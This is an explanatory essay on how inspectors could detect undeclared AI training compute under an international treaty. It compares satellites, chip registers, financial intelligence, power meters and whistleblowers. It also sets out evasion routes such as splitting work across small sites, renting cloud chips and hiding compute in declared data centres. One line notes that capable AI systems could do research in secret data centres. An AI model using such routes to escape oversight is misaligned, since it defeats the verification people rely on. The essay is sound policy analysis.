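Recognising a data centre in a picture is much easier than knowing where to look for one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concentrates on the very largest sites. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI warns that its search may miss data centres below 100 MW, because some are so obscure that no news report or database mentions them. Clymer's program can recognise a 26 MW site, but a site that small may be somewhere nobody thinks to look. Searching everywhere would produce false alarms. If a program wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of 5 million buildings, inspectors would have 5,000 innocent sites to check.

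Even after finding the site, investigators would have to distinguish it from others with similar power use, because neither electricity bills nor satellite images would show that a building was being used to develop AI. Koopmanschap and Barten use a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which its source describes as probably too low. The United States also has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some of them far larger than 26 MW, and smelters and paper mills run day and night too. The $100 million site could be confused with thousands of smaller data centres, as well as hospitals and cold-storage warehouses.

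Chip records avoid these problems in principle, because they can identify the hardware in any building. The draft treaty would require registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together would cost only about $800,000. But today's records could not rule out either project. The larger one would need about 0.1 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and the smaller one 0.01 percent. A million unaccounted-for chips would be enough for fifty $1 billion projects.

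Megawatts also become a poorer guide to computing power as chips improve. At Omaha's current average, 10 MW supports as much computing as 8,400 H100s. At the average that Epoch AI projects for late 2028, it would support almost 23,000. If satellites still can't detect sites below 10 MW by then, the computing that can go unnoticed at one site will nearly triple.

### How researchers rate and combine the methods

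Scher and Thiergart rate financial intelligence as highly feasible and think governments could set it up in less than a year. They give the same rating to satellite images, human sources, tracking of specialist staff and a register of chip owners. They also give it to a system that locates chips by timing their replies to known servers, but think that system would take two to four years.

In these ratings, "high" means that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technical obstacle to introducing the measure, assuming governments are as determined as the United States was after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The ratings don't measure the chance of catching anyone. They are highest for satellites, even though Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can tell AI data centres from others. The two call their estimates quick and preliminary and have low confidence in most of them.

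Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the search for undeclared computing in two. Inspectors must account for all the work in data centres they know about, and they must check that no large data centre or scattered collection of chips remains hidden. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks:

| Layer | What it would contribute |
|---|---|
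| Security features inside chips | A protected record of what each chip did |
| Devices that intercept traffic between chips | A comparison with the work the operator declared |
| Power meters and other external sensors | An estimate of how much work the chips did in total |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from people who know about a violation |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions that inspectors can follow up |
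| National intelligence | Information that the other side did not agree to provide |

They argue that each layer could verify compliance by itself if states developed it fully, and that several together would compensate if one failed. Satellite images and public information are less robust supplements. They based this on published research, 18 interviews with experts and their own analysis, not on a trial of the whole system. Many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them. The three layers that rely on people are available sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work.

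Combining detection methods helps more when they fail for different reasons. If three methods each miss half of all hidden projects independently, together they miss one in eight, but if all three miss the same half, combining them gains nothing. Satellite images and electricity records can both miss a small data centre, because it looks like an ordinary building and uses an ordinary amount of power. A payment record or a whistleblower therefore adds more to satellite images than electricity records do.

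Scher's 2026 paper lists 28 measures for verifying limits on AI research itself, including research that needs few chips. Eight of the measures are for covert projects, and among these Scher ranks whistleblowers first and intelligence gathering second. Intelligence gathering includes financial intelligence, which Scher would use to look for purchases, chip rentals and hiring. The ranking is an informal judgement of costs and benefits.

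Rahman is less hopeful about whistleblowers, rating them highly effective against private groups but not against states, because a whistleblower programme in one country cannot easily reach or protect insiders in another. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers' families, which might help, but the Manhattan Project's huge workforce did not expose it.

### Scattered, rented, declared and very small projects

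Rahman's simulations suggest that a determined developer could train a large model across many sites that each fall below proposed registration limits, though at a higher cost. Chip registers and financial intelligence are better suited to detecting such a project than a site-by-site search, because spreading out the work does not reduce the number of chips needed and usually increases it. More sites also require more installers and maintenance staff, any of whom could report what they saw. If inspectors find one site, they may be able to use its records to find others.

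A developer that rents computing power needs no building or chips of its own. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million pays for 5,700 chips running continuously for a year, more than twice as many as the same money would buy outright. Satellite images would show only the cloud company's existing data centre. The cloud company would have the contract, usage logs and payment records, so a legal duty to identify large customers would be much more useful here than a search for secret buildings. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only two would require such checks on cloud customers, and only two include financial intelligence.

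The largest undeclared sums may be hidden inside declared data centres. Suppose inspectors can measure the power used for declared work at Omaha only to within 5 percent. Up to 12 MW could then go unexplained, enough for nearly 10,000 H100-equivalents that cost about $450 million. In a one-gigawatt data centre, the same error would cover 50 MW and about $2.2 billion of construction and hardware. A project can therefore exceed a $1 billion trigger and still be too small for inspectors to notice inside a known data centre.

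Electricity sets some limit on hidden work, because every operation uses energy. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper bound on the undeclared computing consistent with a given set of power readings, but leaves open how tight that bound is when the operator is trying to cheat. Other researchers have used power readings to tell one kind of AI work from another, but Scher and Thiergart point out that nobody in those studies was trying to deceive the measuring system. They are more hopeful about inspectors who first take readings while checking the code and then look for departures from them. The power meters would also have to cover everything in the building, including older chips and machines that do no AI work, which makes the expected total harder to calculate.

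Tracking chips, electricity or money is unlikely to reveal research that needs very little hardware. Scher cites a 2025 analysis by Peter Barnett, who found that researchers had developed around half of the new methods behind two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than eight H100s. Scher calls research on this scale "effectively undetectable". At Rahman's prices, a server with eight H100s costs about $330,000, a three-thousandth of a $1 billion trigger, and it uses roughly as much power as a few large household appliances.

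Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team that wants to build a leading model will eventually need far more computing power. Scher proposes reviewing training code at known data centres for unfamiliar methods, which could expose secret research when the team tries to use it at a larger scale. Such reviews would not help if the team also had enough hidden chips for the large run. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, partly because capable AI systems could use them to do the research as well as the training.

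### How likely is detection, and how soon?

Most published estimates of the chance of detection are qualitative. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that investigators could find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them, but could not rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. At Rahman's prices, the hardware for a site in that range would cost about $500 million to $5 billion. Koopmanschap and Barten stress that the 10,000 figure rests on one open study, that intelligence agencies may do better, and that researchers have hardly examined deliberate concealment.

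*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is more confident, concluding that a combination of methods would make it "highly unlikely" that a secret operation spread over many sites could stay hidden. MIRI advocates an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, a policy that would be hard to defend if nobody could enforce it. The conclusion assumes that governments have adopted the measures in MIRI's proposed agreement, so it is only weak evidence of what they would find today.

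Investigators are also more likely to find a project the longer it runs. Rahman calculates that under current conditions a training run longer than about four and a half months makes little sense, because a developer who started later could overtake it with better chips and methods. Under a strict agreement that slowed progress, the limit might be about two years. If investigators had a 10 percent chance of finding a project in any three-month period, they would have about a 15 percent chance of catching the shorter run before it ended and a 57 percent chance of catching the longer one. The 10 percent is invented, and nobody has tested a complete detection system well enough to measure the real figure.

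Money trails can give earlier warning than electricity use, because a developer must order chips and equipment before switching them on. That advantage disappears if the project uses chips that its owner bought years ago for another purpose, as High-Flyer did before DeepSeek existed. A bank may also take months to notice a pattern, and a prosecutor may take longer to obtain foreign records.

Even after finding a site and counting its chips, investigators would face the CIA's old problem of turning a count into a budget.

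### Monitoring exposes secrets too

A state might refuse inspections to hide cheating or to protect legitimate secrets. The same data centre may train a declared model, serve customers and analyse intelligence. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that chip inventories and network records could show a rival how fast a country can expand its computing, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do military work. A company would also worry about revealing its training methods.

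Better analysis can make this problem worse. An AI system used to find suspicious gaps in power records might also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Before handing over data, a government also has to consider what a rival's future systems could extract from it. Daley describes a cycle in which states that fear spying provide less information, others remain doubtful and demand more access, and those demands increase the fear.

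The main technical reply is to let inspectors check one claim without seeing everything else. Scher and Thiergart describe a data centre, trusted by both sides, where inspectors could rerun part of a declared job and report only whether the results match. Establishing trust in its hardware may take years. Baker and colleagues would limit checks to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, vet the monitoring devices jointly, and require several parties to approve any enforcement action. Limiting checks to large projects protects small laboratories, but the 2,000-chip project would be close to the threshold.

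Daley calls the goal "filterability" and says the inspected side should be able to check what inspectors collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six limited verification tasks. Daley does not think this shows the approach would work across a whole agreement, against a state with its own satellites and spies.

Governments could also test detection methods together before they negotiate. Scientists did this for nuclear explosions, and negotiators later used the results in the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. That took two decades, so Daley proposes short rounds of testing for AI to measure what each method detects, what it reveals and how quickly it gives a warning.

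Test results would not settle how much uncertainty is acceptable. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about risk, not findings from seismology. The treaty that followed left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Negotiators who wanted to limit AI spending would similarly have to choose the largest hidden project they could tolerate.

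Financial monitoring would require banks and cloud companies to collect information about many customers who have nothing to do with secret AI projects. Scher warns that governments could use this monitoring against political opponents or legitimate researchers, and suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches. That would restrain inspectors who cross borders, but not a government that uses the same records to watch its own citizens.
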